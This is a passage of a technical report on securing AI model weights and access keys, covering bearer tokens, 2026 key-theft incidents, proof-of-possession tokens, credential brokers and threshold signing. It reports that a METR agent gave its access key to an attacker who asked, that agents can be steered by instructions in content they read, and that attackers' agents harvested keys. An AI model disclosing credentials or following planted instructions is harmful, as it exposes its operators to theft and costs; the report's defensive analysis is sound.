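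Attackers can also still guess passwords through the normal login, which is called online guessing. A service can limit this by locking accounts after repeated failures, but an attacker can then lock users out by entering wrong passwords. The limit also applies to each account separately, so an attacker can try the few most common passwords on a million accounts. In OPAQUE, the device checks whether the password is right before it sends its last message, so an attacker could stop there after each wrong guess to keep it from being counted. Bourdrez and colleagues therefore advise servers to treat each login as a failure until the last message arrives.

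These attacks are much less of a problem between machines, which can use long random keys that nobody types or guesses.

### Programs that hide what they compare

If a program checks a password against a stored hash, anyone can read its code without learning the password, provided the password is hard to guess. The theory of obfuscation is about whether other programs can hide secrets in the same way. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is unintelligible. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2001) defines this precisely. It compares someone who has the code with someone who can only give the program inputs and read its outputs. The obfuscation is secure if the first person can compute nothing that the second can't.

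The simplest interesting case is a program that contains a secret *x* and outputs only whether its input equals *x*. A perfectly random hash function would make *x* easy to hide, because the program could store the hash of *x* instead of *x* itself. But real hash functions are fixed formulas, so proving that *x* stays hidden requires stating exactly what is assumed about them.

*Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (Canetti, 1997) proposed a randomised hash for this purpose. In its basic form, the program stores a random number *r* and the power *r*<sup>*x*</sup>, where *x* is the secret. To check an input *y*, it computes *r*<sup>*y*</sup> and compares the result with the stored power. The security proof assumes that the Diffie–Hellman problem, which concerns such powers, stays hard even when the secret exponent isn't uniformly random, as long as it is too unpredictable to guess.

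Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, instead used a public function π that maps *n*-bit strings to *n*-bit strings, with no two mapped to the same one. Wee assumed that any efficient algorithm can reverse π for only a small number of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings. The program contains 3*n* random strings and one bit for each. The first bit records whether the first random string selects an even or odd number of 1s from *x*. The second bit records the same for the second random string and π(*x*), the third for the third random string and π(π(*x*)), and so on. To check an input, the program recomputes all the bits from that input and compares them with the stored ones. For a 256-bit secret there are 768 bits, and the chance that a particular wrong input matches them all is one in 2<sup>768</sup>.

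To show that these bits don't reveal *x*, Wee considered an attacker who tries to use them to answer a yes-or-no question about *x*. If the bits helped with many different secrets, one could use the attacker's method to reverse π for many strings, which the assumption rules out. The bits can therefore help with only a short list of secrets. Someone with the sealed box could try every entry on that list and learn about as much as the attacker.

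Wee claimed only that something like this assumption is unavoidable, not that the assumption was reasonable. If certain logical puzzles could be solved noticeably faster than by trying every answer, nobody could hide equality checks in this sense. The guarantee doesn't make weak passwords safe, because an attacker with the sealed box can still try every password in a dictionary.

In *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*, Canetti and Dakdouk extended the idea to programs that return a stored string when given the right input. Such a program is effectively a file encrypted with a password. A developer could store a model this way, but anyone who entered the password would get readable weights.

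### Why no method can hide every program

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator works for all programs. Their argument uses two programs that share two long random secrets, α and β. Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β.

Someone who can run C and D but can't see their code will practically never enter α, so they will see only zeros and couldn't tell if somebody replaced C with a program that always returns zeros. Someone who has the code can tell by giving the code of C to D as input, because D returns 1 for the real C and 0 for the replacement. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled C still has to return β when it receives α, and the scrambled D still has to return 1 when it receives the code of such a program. Joining C and D into one program,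 with an extra input that selects between them, gives a single program that nobody can obfuscate.

The proof needs another step for programs with a fixed input length, because the scrambled code of C may be too long for D to take as input. Barak and colleagues changed D so that it outputs an encrypted α and performs single operations on encrypted bits. Someone with the scrambled code can then run C on the encrypted α one operation at a time, without giving D the whole program. Barak and colleagues also constructed programs whose full original code anyone can recover from any version that does the same thing, however scrambled.

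The theorem leaves open whether a trained neural network can be obfuscated. Barak and colleagues called their counterexample somewhat contrived and did not rule out obfuscation for a narrower class of useful programs. But a method for neural networks would have to rely on some property specific to trained ones. Under common assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, the counterexample also exists among circuits with a fixed number of layers, in which each element adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. Simple neural networks can do the same calculation, so no method can hide every possible network.

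Even a perfect obfuscator would solve only part of the developer's problem, because a thief could still copy the obfuscated program and run it. With a copied password check, the thief can only test guesses, but a copied model will answer any prompt. Hiding the weights would make it harder to retrain the model or study how it works, but would not stop the thief from using it.

Cryptographers have since focused on a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out. The first candidate construction appeared in 2013, and later ones rely on better-understood assumptions, but all are far too slow for a program as large as a language model. Indistinguishability obfuscation also doesn't guarantee that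 any particular secret stays hidden. If every program with a model's behaviour revealed some fact about the weights, the obfuscated version would reveal it too.

Comparing hashes is still useful for checking which weight file a server has. A developer can compute a 32-byte hash of a one-terabyte weight file and have each server recompute it before loading the model, so that the server doesn't load a damaged or altered file. The hash doesn't have to be secret, because nobody can work out the weights from it or use it to run the model. Hashes are less useful for finding stolen copies, because a thief can change one weight very slightly, which completely changes the hash but barely affects how the model behaves.

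## Access keys that are sent with every request

An access key is long and random enough for a service to store only a plain hash of it without worrying about guesses. But the program that uses the key can prove that it has it only by sending the whole key, and it does so with every request. Security engineers call such a key a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who holds a copy of it. (It has nothing to do with the tokens of text that a language model reads and writes.)

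A request to a language model has a header, which contains the key, and a body, which contains the question. The service hashes the key, finds the customer whose stored hash matches, answers the question and charges that customer. Since the key is the same every time, a thief who copies it from one request can use it to send others.

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the usual encryption for internet connections, hides the key from anyone who intercepts the traffic. It protects only the path between the two machines that set up the connection, and a request often crosses several connections. Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a server that forwards them to different AI providers and tracks the cost. The provider may also have a proxy at the edge of its network that decrypts requests and passes them on. Each of these machines holds the unencrypted request in memory, including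 any key it contains. If an engineer sets one of them to log whole requests while looking for a fault, the key ends up in the log and in every backup of the log.

### Where thieves took keys in 2026

A stolen key to an AI service lets the thief run expensive models while the customer pays. Google investigated several such thefts in 2026 through its threat-intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one case in which an attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) lists the calls and the bill separately, so the charges may have built up over a longer period.

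The keys in that case went to a resale service that charged about $60 a month for an unlimited plan, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google concluded that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. Google sells cloud services and security work, and Mandiant's cases come from companies that ask for its help, so these cases show how expensive a theft can become but not how common thefts are.

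In the largest theft, an attacker took more than 50,000 credentials from about 19,000 servers between 9 and 19 November, according to records found by the security company CloudSEK. The server count rests on the attacker's own list (Mint, 2026). TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* reports that only 2,989 of the credentials, about one in eighteen, were for AI services. Most of the others were application secrets, login tokens and credentials for databases and cloud accounts. CloudSEK has a commercial interest in such findings, and it published a tool that companies can use to check whether the campaign affected them.

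METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported the theft of one of its own access keys (METR, 2026) and had no product to sell by doing so. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks, on a personal cloud server. A software fault had silently switched off the login. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key, and the agent gave it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The extra traffic did not stand out because METR's own tests use many credits and produce many errors, and METR received no bill that might have alerted it.

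Gateways attract attackers because they store many customers' keys. On Amazon's security blog, CJ Moses described campaigns that ran from 3 October to 5 November and used Artex, an open-source framework in which AI agents test systems for weaknesses. The attackers' agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy servers, and the requests included the agents' records of their work. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents collected keys from exposed gateways and AI applications and pooled the ones that worked to pay for further searches. The records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them. Amazon sells cloud services, and some of the potential victims were its customers.

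OpenCode, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers, ran a similar store of keys. Its Console service let a team share access to AI models by storing the team's keys centrally and adding them to requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. Team members never saw the keys. On 16 October, intruders got into an old system that OpenCode was about to retire, and the breach affected 1.4 percent of Console users. Some of them reported charges of more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*. OpenCode called the theft a distillation attack, meaning that the thieves wanted the models' answers to train an imitation, but outside experts doubted that anyone had shown this.

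Thieves also find keys that developers have published by mistake. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) reports that the cloud security company Wiz searched the code-sharing site GitHub for secrets leaked by 50 leading AI companies and found working ones from 65 percent of them. One leaked credential gave access to about a thousand private models. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports that Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, found 2,863 live Google keys on the public internet, and that the mobile security company Quokka found over 35,000 Google keys in 250,000 Android apps.

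Attackers get some keys directly from users. One group in Google's investigation ran a fake sign-up page where visitors pasted data containing a working access token. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes a programming tool that had copied developers' tokens for a month.

No one reported in any of these cases that a thief had read a key from an encrypted connection. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, described in UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Moore put decoy credentials into nearly two million prompts and sent each decoy to only one provider. Attackers later tried hundreds of the decoy Amazon keys, some within hours, and Moore found signs of a break-in at three or more hosting providers. In some cases the provider had rejected the request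 before any model ran, which suggested to him that someone was copying data where it entered the provider's systems. The decoys were in the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show anyone stealing the customers' own access keys, but a machine that can copy whole requests could copy those keys too.

Investigators may be missing some interception, because a tapped line leaves fewer traces than a server break-in. Even so, stronger encryption between the machines would not have prevented any of these thefts. Companies still need encryption, because without it keys would be easy to steal from the network. The additional defences have to work even after a thief has copied the request, and preferably even after a thief has broken into one of the machines that handled it.

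### Limiting what a stolen key can do

The simplest limit is an expiry time. If the charges of nearly $1 million in Google's case built up evenly over eight hours, a key that expired after one hour would have limited them to about $125,000, and a fifteen-minute key to about $31,000.

However, thieves can do a lot in fifteen minutes. *AI Token Jacking* (Smith) reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found stolen keys in use at resale services within minutes. *AWS Security Digest #260* (zabuqasem) summarises experiments in which AI agents needed about a minute to get from a leaked Amazon key to copies of private files. Cancelling a key by hand can take longer than that to take effect. The Next Web cites a finding by the security company Aikido that deleted Google keys kept working for up to 23 minutes.

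Expiry also fails if the thief keeps access to the machine, because they can collect each new key as it arrives. METR's attacker and the one CloudSEK tracked both left themselves a way back into the servers. If the program gets its next key by using a permanent password stored on the same disk, the thief will take that instead. A cloud platform can remove the need for a stored password by checking that the program is running on one of its machines and issuing it short-lived tokens on that basis.

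Developers can also restrict what each key can access, but that access can expand without anyone noticing. The Google keys that Truffle Security found were once harmless because they only identified a project for billing, so developers had put them in public web pages, for instance to display a map. When somebody switched on Google's Gemini models in the same project, the old keys began to work for Gemini and gave access to files stored there. New keys were unrestricted by default. Google told The Hacker News that it now detects leaked keys and blocks them from Gemini.

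In several of Mandiant's cases, attackers used stolen cloud keys to turn on AI services that the victim had not been using. They could not have done this if the keys had lacked permission to change account settings. Such restrictions can still fail if the software that enforces them has a flaw. One attacker exploited a vulnerability in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

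A spending cap limits the cost even if nobody notices the theft. METR could not set one because the developer offered no cap for that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. After the OpenCode breach, the head of BreachLock, a company that sells security tests, advised in Global Security Mag (2026) that customers use a separate key for each project and have the provider cap spending on each one.

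A thief can still spend up to the cap, and the owner's own programs may then stop working. Caps also don't protect any private data the key gives access to. Alerts work best against sudden spikes in spending, and some thieves avoid causing them. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes a criminal hacking tool that lets its buyer paste in stolen keys and set a budget, which could make the spending harder to notice.

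### Tokens that need a second key

A service can make a copied token useless by requiring proof of possession. The client (the program making the request) shows that it holds a key by using it to compute an answer, without sending the key.

In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity when the connection starts, using a certificate that contains its public key and a signature made with its private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same. The internet standard RFC 8705 (2020) ties access tokens to the client's certificate. The server that issues the token writes a hash of the certificate into it, and the service accepts the token only over a connection on which the client has used that certificate. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the client's private key.

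The proof applies to only one connection, which is a weakness when a proxy sits between the client and the service. The proxy completes the TLS exchange with the client, so the service never receives the client's signature and must rely on the proxy's report of which certificate the client used. An intruder who controls the proxy can use any token that passes through it by falsifying that report.

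DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, attaches the proof to each request instead. RFC 9449 (2023) defines it. Suppose a company's program wants to send a question to a language model:

1. The program generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It asks the server that issues tokens for an access token, and includes its public key and a short signed message. The issuer checks the signature, confirms that the program may have a token, and ties the token to a hash of the public key.
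3. The program writes a proof for this one request, with the contents below, and signs it with the private key.
4. It sends the token, the proof and the question to the AI service.
5. The service checks the signature with the public key in the proof. It hashes that public key and compares the result with the hash tied to the token. Then it checks the rest of the proof against the request.

| Contents of the proof | Example | Misuse it prevents |
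|---|---|---|
| Public key | The program's public key | Pairing the token with another key |
| Type of request and address | A submission to the model's address | Sending the proof to another service |
| Time | 10:00:00 | Using the proof much later |
| Random identifier | 7f3a91c2 | Using the proof twice, if the service keeps a list |
| Hash of the token | 32 bytes | Using the proof with another token |

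If the service accepts each proof for one minute, a thief who finds this request in a log at 10:05 can't use it. The token is still valid, but using it requires a new proof, which the thief can't sign.

An intruder who controls a gateway while a request passes through it could hold back the request and use its proof to ask a different question, because the proof covers the address but not the question. If the service keeps a list of used identifiers, each stolen proof works for only one request, whereas a single stolen bearer token would be enough for all 500,000.

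An intruder on the client's machine can copy the private key if it is stored in a file. A hardware key store prevents copying, but the intruder can still have it sign requests until the break-in ends. The intruder could also collect signed proofs dated in the future and use them later. To prevent this, the service can give the client a random number to include in its next proofs and change that number regularly.

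How much DPoP would have helped in 2026 depends on where the private keys would have been stored. The token that somebody pasted into a fake web page would have been useless to the thieves, because they would not have had the private key. But METR's agent might have handed over a private key as readily as an access key if it could read the file. OpenCode's Console made requests for its customers, so it would have had to sign them too, and the intruders might have found the signing keys where they found the access keys. Developers who publish access keys on GitHub can also publish private keys there.

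Amazon's cloud has long used another form of proof. The client computes a code from its secret key and the contents of the request, and sends the code instead of the key. The code also covers the request body, so an interceptor can't replace the prompt without invalidating the code. But Amazon has to compute the same code to check it, which it can't do from a hash of the key, so it must hold secret key material. A service that uses bearer tokens can store them as hashes, but it receives the full token with every request. DPoP avoids both problems because the service needs only the public key to check a signature.

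The main AI services still accepted plain keys in late 2026, as the OpenCode thefts show for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some stronger options already existed in 2025, when OpenAI offered mutual TLS as a trial feature and Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms accepted tokens that expired after about an hour. Amazon accepted signed requests for models on its Bedrock platform, but that year it also introduced bearer keys there as a simpler alternative. A customer who switches to a stronger method also has to delete or block the old keys, because a thief could otherwise go on using them.

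### Browser sessions tied to one device

People who use AI services in a browser have the same problem after they log in. The service gives the browser a session token, usually in a small file called a cookie, and the browser returns it with every request. Someone who copies the cookie can skip the login, including any second step such as a code from a phone. The credentials in both Google's and CloudSEK's cases included stolen session tokens.

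Google has been developing device-bound session credentials for its Chrome browser since 2024. When the user logs in, the browser creates a key pair, registers the public key with the service, and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip if there is one. The service then issues cookies that last only a few minutes. When a cookie is about to expire, the service sends a random challenge, the browser signs it with the private key, and the service returns a new cookie.

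Signing every few minutes takes less work than creating a DPoP proof for every request, and websites can leave most of their software unchanged because it still receives ordinary cookies. But a stolen cookie works until it expires, and malware on the computer can keep stealing fresh ones or send requests through the browser. If the malware is already there when the user logs in, it may be able to register its own key. The method also requires support from both the browser and the website, and it doesn't protect programs that use access keys.

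### Keeping the key away from the agent

Storing a credential in an AI agent is risky. The agent reads web pages, messages and files that strangers may have written, and instructions in them can influence what it does. An agent that can read its own key can reveal it, as METR's agent did. It can also copy the key into a prompt by accident, for example when it opens a configuration file to find a fault. The key then travels to the model's provider through any resellers in between, where the decoys in Moore's experiment leaked.

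A credential broker is a separate program that keeps the real key outside the agent's environment. The agent sends its requests to the broker, which adds the key and forwards them. zabuqasem describes a version for Amazon's cloud that gives the agent a fake access key, which the agent uses to sign its requests. The broker checks the signature, signs the request again with the real key and records which permissions the agent used. The real key never reaches the agent or the model behind it, and a thief who steals the fake key can't use it with Amazon directly.

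A second design in the same digest keeps short-lived credentials in the memory of a broker on the same machine, instead of in files or settings where an agent might come across them. This protects against accidental copying. Whether it also stops a manipulated agent depends on what the broker returns. If the broker returns the credential itself, the agent can pass it on, and only the credential's short lifetime limits the damage.

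With bearer keys, the broker also has to check each request's destination against a fixed list of approved addresses for that key. Otherwise, an agent could send a request to an unapproved server, and the broker would deliver the key there. The broker should also remove the key from any reply before the agent sees it, because some services repeat parts of a faulty request in their error messages.

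A thief who controls the agent doesn't need the key, because the broker will sign or complete any request the agent is allowed to send. Even with a broker, the attacker at METR could have used up credits by continuing to question the agent through the open web page. But METR could have stopped this by closing the page, the broker could have capped the number of requests, and the attacker would have had no key to take away and sell.

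The broker has to be secure, since it holds the real credentials of every agent that uses it. OpenCode's Console, one such broker, hid keys from team members as intended, but it also stored many customers' keys in one place, and a break-in on one old system exposed them. In April 2026 the hosting company Vercel was breached through access it had granted to an outside AI tool. Trend Micro, which sells security software, points out that Vercel stored credentials unencrypted unless customers marked them as sensitive, so an intruder with internal access could read them. A company can reduce this danger by running a separate broker for each project and giving it only short-lived credentials with narrow rights, so that a break-in exposes only a few keys that soon expire.

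## Signing with a key that is never put together

Dividing a signing key into shares protects it only until a machine puts them together to sign. With some signature schemes, each holder can compute part of the signature from their own share, so no machine has to put the key together. Combining the parts gives what cryptographers call a threshold signature, which looks as if one signer had made it with the whole key.

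### Why Schnorr signatures are easy to divide

In the scheme named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, the private key is a number *s* and the public key is *g*<sup>*s*</sup>, from which nobody can practically recover *s*. Signing a message takes three steps:

1. The signer picks a random number *k*, called a nonce, for this signature only and computes *R* = *g*<sup>*k*</sup>.
2. The signer hashes *R*, the public key and the message together, which gives a number *c*, the challenge.
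3. The signer computes *z* = *k* + *c* · *s*.

The signature consists of *R* and *z*. Anyone can check it by testing whether *g*<sup>*z*</sup> equals *R* · (*g*<sup>*s*</sup>)<sup>*c*</sup>. The nonce *k* has to stay secret because *z* and *c* are public, so anyone who knew *k* could compute *s* as (*z* − *k*)/*c*.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla hold the key *s* = 42 in Shamir shares with a threshold of two, *c* is 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. Ana's share is 73 and Ben's is 7, and doubling hers and subtracting his would restore the key. If they first multiply their shares by 5, they get 74 and 35. Then 2 · 74 − 35 = 113, which reduces to 16. Since 5 · 42 = 210 also reduces to 16, they have computed *c* · *s* without putting *s* together.

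This works because the formula for *z* is linear in the secrets, meaning it only multiplies them by public numbers and adds the results. Restoring a secret from Shamir shares is linear too, so the holders can do the two calculations in either order.

They can divide the nonce by each choosing a part of it. If Ana picks 20 and Ben picks 60, then *k* is 80, which neither of them knows. They publish *g*<sup>20</sup> and *g*<sup>60</sup>, whose product is *R*.

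| Modulo 97 | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the nonce | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Part of *c* · *s* | 2 · 74 = 51 | −35 = 62 | 16 |
| Part of *z* | 71 | 25 | 96 |

A single signer with the key 42 and the nonce 80 would also get 96. Ben sees Ana's 71 but can't work out her share from it without knowing her part of the nonce.

### The two rounds of FROST

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a complete protocol. Like OPAQUE, FROST has the consensus of an internet research group but is not an official standard. A coordinator passes messages between the signers.

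In the first round, each signer picks two nonces, *d* and *e*, and sends the coordinator *g*<sup>*d*</sup> and *g*<sup>*e*</sup>. The signers can do this before anyone knows what they will sign.

In the second round, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of these values. Each signer then:

1. hashes the public key, the message, the list and their own number to get a binding factor *b*, which differs from signer to signer;
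2. computes *R* by multiplying together *g*<sup>*d*</sup> · (*g*<sup>*e*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup> for all signers, and hashes it with the public key and the message to get *c*;
3. returns *d* + *e* · *b* + λ · *c* · (own share), where λ is the fixed multiplier for restoring the key (2 for Ana and −1 for Ben);
4. deletes both nonces.

The coordinator adds the answers to get *z* and checks the finished signature.

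The second nonce prevents an attack on earlier schemes. If each signer had only one, a dishonest signer could start many signatures at once, choose his own values after seeing everyone else's, and combine the answers into a signature that the others never approved. In FROST, changing the message or any value on the list changes every binding factor, so he can no longer combine the answers into a forged signature.

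The coordinator never receives a secret. FROST prevents forgery even if an attacker controls the coordinator and all but one of the signers needed to reach the threshold. A signer can still block a signature by not responding or by sending an incorrect response. The coordinator can identify an incorrect response by checking it against the public key for that signer's share, and then try again with another signer.

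If a dealer generates the key and hands out shares, the whole key exists on the dealer's machine until the dealer deletes it. Distributed key generation avoids this. Each holder picks a random number and splits it into Shamir shares, one for each holder. Each holder then adds up the shares it receives, including its own, which gives it a share of the sum of all the random numbers. That sum is the private key, which no machine has ever held.

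### How a reused nonce reveals the key

If a signer uses the same *k* for two messages, the signatures contain *z*<sub>1</sub> = *k* + *c*<sub>1</sub> · *s* and *z*<sub>2</sub> = *k* + *c*<sub>2</sub> · *s*. Subtracting one from the other removes *k*:

*s* = (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>) / (*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>)

In the example, the first signature has *c* = 5 and *z* = 96. If a second signature uses the same nonce and has *c* = 8, its *z* is 80 + 8 · 42 = 416, or 28 modulo 97. Anyone who sees both signatures can subtract the first *z* from the second to get 28 − 96 = −68, or 29 modulo 97. The challenges differ by 3, so 3 times the key must also be 29 modulo 97. The key is therefore 42, since 3 · 42 = 126, or 29 modulo 97.

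Predictable nonces are just as dangerous. According to *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026), they let outsiders recover the key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software.

A single signer can avoid depending on a random number generator by computing the nonce from the private key and the message. Each message then has its own nonce, which stays the same if the message is signed again. Deriving nonces this way is unsafe for threshold signatures, because Ben could ask Ana to sign the same message several times and change his own nonces each time. The challenge would change while Ana's nonces stayed the same, and Ben could soon solve for her share. FROST signers therefore make each nonce by hashing their share with 32 fresh random bytes.

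### ECDSA, running times and standards

The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a long-standing US standard, is harder to divide. Its signature contains (*h* + *r* · *s*)/*k*, where *h* is the hash of the message and *r* is a number derived from *R*. Both *s* and *k* have to stay divided, and the formula is not linear in them. The holders can't each invert their part of *k* and add the results, because 1/2 + 1/4 is not 1/(2 + 4), for example. They also have to compute the product of two secrets, 1/*k* and *s*.

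*Threshold ECDSA in Two Rounds* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid dividing by *k* directly. The holders create another split random number, γ, and jointly compute shares of *k* · γ and *s* · γ. They use these shares to reveal *k* · γ and γ · (*h* + *r* · *s*). Dividing the second number by the first cancels γ and leaves the signature. Nobody learns *k*, because γ hides it. Most of the work is computing shares of the two products, which requires extra computation between every pair of holders.

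The first practical schemes for any threshold needed eight rounds of messages, and later ones needed four and then three. The scheme by Lyu and colleagues needs two, as FROST does. With three signers, the Lyu scheme takes about 200 milliseconds of processor time before the message is known and less than one millisecond afterwards.

Near One (2026), which runs a threshold-signing service for blockchains, timed FROST and two ECDSA schemes on a laptop. The times below are for one participant in a group with enough signers to withstand six dishonest ones.

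| Scheme | Signers | Computation before the message is known | Computation afterwards | Rounds | Data received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROST | 7 | 0.42 ms | 0.35 ms | 2 | 1.5 kB |
| ECDSA, Near One's existing scheme | 7 | 199 ms | 0.11 ms | 11 or more | 597 kB |
| ECDSA, scheme requiring an honest majority | 13 | 4.9 ms | 0.11 ms | 4 | 7.5 kB |

Over long distances, network delays take far more time than the computation. If every round adds 100 milliseconds, FROST takes about 0.2 seconds, the honest-majority scheme 0.4 and the existing scheme at least 1.3. These totals are calculated from the laptop measurements because Near One had not yet run the comparison over a real network. Even the slowest is fast enough for signing software releases.

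Near One found no situation in which its existing ECDSA scheme was the better choice. But to withstand six dishonest signers, the faster scheme needs 13 signers in total, while the existing one needs only seven. A company may struggle to find 13 machines or people that an attacker couldn't compromise together.

A large quantum computer could break both Schnorr signatures and ECDSA. NIST has standardised a replacement, ML-DSA, but it is awkward to split among several signers because they have to discard attempts that would leak information about the key. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports signing times of 4 milliseconds with two signers and 60 milliseconds with 32, in a version that relies on protected hardware. A version that replaces the hardware with a two-party computation took 17 to 94 milliseconds. These tests also ran on a single machine, without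 network delays.

NIST has not yet standardised any threshold scheme. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asked research teams for specifications, open-source code and performance tests. Existing software must be able to check the resulting signatures, so a developer could divide its signing key without changing anything on customers' computers. By November 2026, NIST had held three rounds of preview talks and listed 60 entries, including FROST and several schemes for ECDSA and ML-DSA. The original deadline for complete submissions was 19 October, and NIST had not confirmed a new one. It planned a first report for about 2027, which may recommend further steps. Developers who choose FROST now should expect to replace it, because NIST plans to disallow its own quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035.

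### Keeping the whole key in one device

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a whole private key and signs with it. Other machines send it messages or hashes and receive signatures. If the owner configures it never to export the key, an intruder who takes over a connected server can't copy the key. This is simpler than threshold signing because one device computes the whole signature, using ECDSA or any other scheme it supports.

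The key is then only as safe as that device. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) examined trusted platform modules, smaller security components in ordinary computers that also sign without releasing the key. In two of them, from Intel and STMicroelectronics, the time taken to produce an ECDSA signature depended slightly on the nonce. An attacker could learn enough about the nonces from these timings to calculate the private key without opening the chip.

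With threshold signing, the same flaw in one signer's hardware would reveal at most that signer's share. This advantage disappears if all the signers use the same faulty chip. Threshold signing also lets Ana and Carla sign if Ben's machine fails, whereas the owner of a single module needs a backup of the key and has to protect that too.

### Getting signatures without stealing the key

Threshold signing and hardware security modules both prevent theft of the key, but an intruder may only need to use it. Suppose a build server builds programs from source code and sends them to three threshold signers, which sign whatever arrives. An intruder on that server can submit a malicious program and get a valid signature without breaking into any of the signers. A hardware security module that accepts requests from the same server would also sign the program.

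An intruder who can only submit signing requests can do less damage than one who has a copy of the key. Someone with a copy can sign privately until every customer stops trusting that key. Without a copy, the intruder has to send each request to the signers and can't get new signatures once the company has shut them out. But signatures they have already obtained stay valid unless the company revokes them or customers' software is updated to reject them.

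Since every signature requires a request, the signers can apply approval rules. Connolly and colleagues recommend that they check each message so that they don't act as "signing oracles" for anyone who asks. They usually need the message itself, because they can't tell from a 32-byte hash whether a program is malicious. Each signer could build the program independently from approved source code and sign only if the result matched the submitted file exactly. This would catch a change made on the build server, but not malicious code that reviewers had already approved. Human approvers could also miss malicious code if they see the request only on a screen that the intruder controls.

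A limit on the number of signatures helps when an attacker needs many, for example to forge access tokens for thousands of customers. It does little to protect software updates, where one malicious signature may be enough. Threshold signers also have to account for the threshold when they set their limits. If any two of three signers can produce a signature and each signer allows two a day, an attacker who uses a different pair each time can get three signatures a day.

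A company can find misuse afterwards by comparing the signatures in its logs with its list of releases. A finished FROST signature doesn't show who took part, so the signers have to record this themselves. As long as the attacker controls fewer signers than the threshold, every signature involves at least one honest signer, whose log will contain it. With a single module, an intruder who has taken over the server that holds the log may be able to erase the only record.

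### Decrypting a file key with shares

The holders of a divided private key can also decrypt together, and Brandão and Peralta's call covers this use. A developer encrypts a file of weights with a random file key. The developer then picks a random number *t*, stores *U* = *g*<sup>*t*</sup> beside the file, and hides the file key by XORing it with a hash of (*g*<sup>*s*</sup>)<sup>*t*</sup>. Anyone who can compute *U*<sup>*s*</sup>, which equals (*g*<sup>*s*</sup>)<sup>*t*</sup>, can recover the file key.

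A server that needs the weights sends *U* to Ana and Ben. If they approve, Ana returns *U*<sup>73</sup> and Ben returns *U*<sup>7</sup>. The server squares Ana's answer and divides by Ben's, which gives *U*<sup>139</sup>. Because exponents wrap around at 97, this equals *U*<sup>42</sup>, or *U*<sup>*s*</sup>. The server can now recover the file key, but it has not learned *s* and can't decrypt other files protected by the same private key. Ana and Ben can apply the same approval rules, limits and logs as for signatures.

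A signature is meant to be public, so it doesn't matter who receives it. Here, though, the server receives the file key and can decrypt the whole file, and Ana and Ben can't withdraw their approval afterwards. NIST's call also covers ways to divide the file key itself, so that its holders decrypt the data jointly. For a terabyte of weights encrypted in the usual 16-byte blocks, the holders would have to process 62.5 billion blocks together, and the server would still receive the weights in plaintext.

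## Moving weights from storage to the processor

When training ends, a model's weights are on machines that the developer controls closely. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how this changes once customers start using the model. The developer copies the weights to many machines, often rented ones in other companies' data centres, and the weights stay in memory there for long periods.

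Suppose a developer moves a one-terabyte model from its training cluster to cloud storage, and then to a rented server with eight GPUs, the most common type of accelerator. The weights cross two network links, then a short link from the server's main memory to its GPUs. The decryption key reaches the server over a separate connection.

### Encrypting the weights, then the key

A common way to protect stored weights is envelope encryption, which uses two keys:

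1. Software in the training cluster generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. It sends the data key to a key management service, which encrypts it with a master key and returns the result, called the wrapped key.
3. The software stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights and deletes the data key.
4. The rented server downloads both and sends the wrapped key to the key service.
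5. The service checks that the server has permission, decrypts the data key and returns it.
6. The server decrypts the weights.

The master key never leaves the service, which doesn't have to process the terabyte of weights. To replace the master key, the service only has to decrypt the 32-byte data key and encrypt it again under the new one. Replacing the master key doesn't help if a thief has already copied the data key.

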